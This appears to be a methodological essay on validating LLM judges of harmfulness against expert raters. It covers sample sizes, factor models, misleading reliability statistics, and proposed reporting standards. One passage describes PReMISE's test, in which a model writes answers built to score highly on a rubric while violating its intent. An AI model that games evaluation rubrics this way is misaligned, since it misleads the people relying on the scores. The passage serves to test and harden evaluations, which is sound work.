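The number of answers needed depends on the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose the company will accept a judge if its harmfulness factor's correlation with the experts' factors is at most 0.10 lower than the experts' factors' correlation with each other. In the earlier paired-model example, 300 essays gave a standard error of 0.035 for a factor correlation of 0.85. If 300 answers give the same precision for both correlations in this study, and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.05. The study then needs about 450 answers to have an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 0.10 when the true shortfall is zero.

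DIF tests can need far more answers. The next table shows how many give an 80% chance of detecting that the judge's gap on one criterion differs from its average gap on the other five, allowing for tests of all six criteria. The calculation treats a rating of 4 or 5 as a yes and any lower rating as a no. It assumes that the judge and the expert majority disagree on 30% of answers for each criterion, and that disagreements on different criteria are unrelated.

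| Extra gap on the criterion | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | about 110 |
| 10 percentage points | about 430 |
| 5 percentage points | about 1,740 |

A study with 450 answers can therefore detect a 10-point gap but will usually miss a 5-point gap. No comparably simple formula exists for differences in loadings. The analyst should simulate ratings from the pilot estimates with a known difference built in, and count how often the planned test detects it.

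Collecting more answers can't make up for having few experts. If the standard deviation of experts' average ratings is 0.3 points, the 95% interval for the average of all such experts is ±0.75 points with three experts, ±0.31 with six and ±0.21 with ten. Six seems a sensible minimum for conclusions that apply beyond the panel itself. At three minutes per answer, rating 450 balanced answers, 150 random ones and 60 repeats takes each expert 33 hours, or about 200 hours for a panel of six.

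Extra model judges cost little to run, but judges from the same family add little information. In Anand's data, five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjustment for how each judge used the scale. If disagreement is the average squared difference between standardised scores, and judges from different families correlate at 0.70, then judges from the same family correlate at about 0.86.

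Anand also found that mixing model families doesn't reduce the number of judges a study needs. A mixed panel has larger disagreements to average out, while a panel from one family seems precise partly because the bias its members share doesn't make them disagree.

If the company will use the ratings to compare chatbots, there is another limit. A judge may consistently favour one chatbot's answers for reasons that other judges don't share. With one judge and an unlimited number of prompts, the reliability of the comparison approaches

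variance between chatbots / (variance between chatbots + variance of judges' preferences for particular chatbots)

This ceiling was 0.80 for six current judges scoring answers to MT-Bench prompts from 0 to 5. It depends heavily on the procedure. On matched material with a slightly different panel, using MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80.

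Higher reliability brings only limited gains in accuracy. On summaries that three experts had also rated, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the experts' consensus rose from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped rising before the panel reached its full size.

### Statistics that mislead

Several common statistics require only the judge's ratings, which makes them attractive when experts are expensive. Zhu tested three of them on 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. Zhu chose at random which facts each answer would include, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each fact was present, and 4.72% of its verdicts in the 180 usable replies were wrong.

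KR-20 is Cronbach's alpha for yes/no items, and it rises when responses that satisfy one criterion also tend to satisfy the others. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result on a much longer checklist of the same kind. These are the results with a pass mark of five facts.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
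|---|---|---|
| Correct pass/fail decisions | 0.928 | 1 |
| KR-20 | 0.5223 | 0.5231 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

The judge looks as good as a perfect scorer on KR-20 and better on the last two statistics. The match on KR-20 is partly a coincidence. Random errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which raised it again.

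The choice of answers has a much larger effect. Zhu simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when they hardly differed to 0.68 when they differed widely. A judge with twice the error rate of another could have almost the same KR-20 (0.457 and 0.451) if it scored a more varied set.

Nobody has error-free labels for harmfulness, but researchers can compute the same statistic for each expert and for the judge on the same answers, so that the choice of answers doesn't affect the comparison. Even then, a higher KR-20 for the judge could come from correlated errors.

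Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a more elaborate method. They changed each judge's prompt in three small ways, with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, and fitted a graded response model to the scores from all four versions:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

Here θ_j is the latent quality of response j, α_p is how steeply scores rise with quality under prompt version p, and β_pk is the threshold for a score of k. Each prompt version has its own α and β, but θ is the same for all versions.

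Choi and colleagues accept a judge as consistent if it meets two conditions. First, the variation in latent quality among responses with the same score must be similar under four differently worded prompts, with a standard deviation across prompts below 10% of its mean. Second, reliability, the share of the variance in estimated quality that does not come from estimation error, must be above 0.7. None of the seven judges met both conditions on all 20 criteria for text and images. GPT-4o met both on three of the four criteria for summaries. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to the changes in wording.

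The first condition can miss an important effect of wording, which is a change in how harshly the judge scores. If a new prompt lowered every score by one point, responses that had shared a score would still share one, so the statistic wouldn't change.

Choi and colleagues interpret reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to ...". Zhu objects that their reliability figure, like KR-20, depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven judges had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 for the understandability of dialogue, which suggests that the cause is the material or the yes/no scale more than any one model. GPT-4o's reliability for the naturalness of dialogue was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. The model's basic capability can't have changed between the two,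 so the 0.7 threshold is a poor test of it.

Neither condition concerns the construct. The model infers θ from the judge's own scores, so θ is whatever the judge responds to consistently.

Choi and colleagues then compare the judges with people. On the coherence of summaries, the judges' average latent quality rose steadily with the human score. They conclude that on text tasks, models and people measure the same construct on different scales, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The correlations between individual scores were only 0.2 to 0.5, and a judge that scored length would show the same rising pattern wherever better summaries were longer. Their other main measure of alignment, the Wasserstein distance, compares only the overall distributions of latent quality, so it would not change if a judge's results were shuffled at random among the responses.

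### The order of the analyses

Each analysis should come after the ones needed to interpret it.

1. Check for missing, unreadable and stored replies, and compare repeated runs and phrasings of each judge.
2. Analyse the experts alone, using their repeat ratings and the paired factor model. If they turn out to rate different things, don't average them.
3. Add the judge to the paired model. Compare its factor correlation with each expert to the correlations between experts, then test the loadings, intercepts and residual variances.
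4. Look for DIF on single criteria, with the answers sorted into common strata.
5. Compare the four types of answer and the edited pairs to see whether topic, wording or length affects the ratings.
6. Measure agreement in the random sample, and compare the ratings with any outside outcomes.

The analysis of agreement comes last because agreement is the easiest result to overinterpret. A researcher who has already seen a kappa of 0.80 may explain away a failed test.

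Before collecting any ratings, the researchers should write down which results would suggest that the judge and the experts measure different constructs. In this study, one could be a factor correlation between the judge and the experts that is more than 0.10 below the correlation among the experts. Another could be that, among answers a separate panel considers equally harmful, a sensitive topic raises the judge's ratings by at least 0.3 points more than it raises the experts'. A third could be that the judge detects fewer than half as many of the harmful edits as the experts do. These margins are judgment calls, and the company should base them on the consequences of a wrong rating.

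A non-significant difference doesn't establish equivalence, because a small study will rarely find a significant difference even when one exists. A difference can be considered small enough only if its whole confidence interval lies within the equivalence margin. If part of the interval lies outside, the result is inconclusive.

| Pattern of results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Experts' factors correlate well below 1, and their repeat ratings match their first ones | The experts rate partly different things. Compare the judge with each expert, or revise the rubric. |
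| The judge agrees less well than the experts do, but averaging over runs and phrasings closes the gap | The judge is noisy. This is no evidence of a different construct. |
| The factor correlations and loadings match, but the judge gives higher harmfulness ratings by a similar amount on every criterion | The judge orders answers as the experts do but rates them as more harmful. Subtracting a constant may be enough. |
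| One criterion shows DIF | The judge applies this criterion differently. Reading the answers may show whether it uses another standard or another property. |
| The judge matches the experts in the random sample but not in the balanced one, where the experts still agree with each other | The judge probably relies on the topic more than the experts do. |
| An edit that leaves harmfulness unchanged raises both the judge's and the experts' ratings | The judge and the experts share a proxy. |
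| All differences lie within the margins, including those for the balanced sample and the edited pairs | The judge and the experts respond alike to every property that the study varied. The judge can replace them on similar material. |
| The intervals extend beyond the margins but also include zero | The study is too small to decide. |

A judge might fit more than one pattern, for example by being noisy and also relying on the topic, so the researchers should check every row instead of stopping at the first that fits. Some statistical checks on the ratings are unlikely to detect mild violations at this sample size, so passing them should count for less than the results from the balanced sample and the edits.

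### What reporting proposals ask for

Few published studies come close to this design. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human ratings. Anand examined 227 papers that used a model judge to compare systems, and only about a fifth stated whether the evaluation had been repeated. Several groups have proposed standard reports, but these differ in how much information about the construct they include.

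*LLJ Cards* has the broadest scope, with 45 questions on five cards. The questions cover what researchers are trying to evaluate, how they validated their criteria, what those criteria miss and whether they have tested the judge for validity. These are the right questions, but the cards don't require any particular test. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers commonly offer correlation with human ratings as evidence of validity. A judge whose ratings followed the topic could show that correlation in the typical collection described above.

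*PReMISE* audits a rubric for its structure, the agreement between judges that use it, its fit with human preferences and its resistance to deliberate exploitation. To test resistance to exploitation, one language model writes answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, and another checks whether they do violate it. Roy and colleagues reduced the share of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0% by rewriting criteria. Agreement between judges barely changed (alpha was 0.531 before and 0.519 after), so measuring agreement alone would have missed the improvement. However, the model that checks the attacks may misinterpret the criterion in the same way as the judge.

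The Judge Datasheet comes closest to testing the construct. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for judges that compare two answers. The datasheet reports how often a judge prefers one of two identical or empty answers, whether it detects when one answer meets more requirements than the other, and how wording affects its choice between answers that meet the same requirements. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so that a preference for one position isn't mistaken for a preference for certain wording.

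Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, chose a winner in 67% of comparisons between identical or empty answers. A stricter instruction to declare ties reduced how often Qwen2.5 32B chose between equally good answers from 26% to 0%, but it also reduced how often the model detected a difference of one requirement from 94% to 50%. Someone who measured only false preferences would have considered the new prompt a clear improvement.

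In the datasheet, however, quality means the number of requirements an answer meets, and Usami and colleagues collected no human ratings. The datasheet can therefore show that a judge follows a checklist, but not that experts would rate the same answers the same way. Zhu's proposed report has a similar limitation. It lists the spread of quality among the responses and the judge's rate of each kind of error, but calculating those rates requires correct labels.

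None of these proposals makes it standard for experts to rate answers for which the construct and a likely proxy would lead to different ratings. In a few lines, a report on the harmfulness judge could name the proxy and give the judge's and each expert's average rating for each of the four types of answer. Readers could then see how the judge and the experts rated the harmless answers about sensitive topics.
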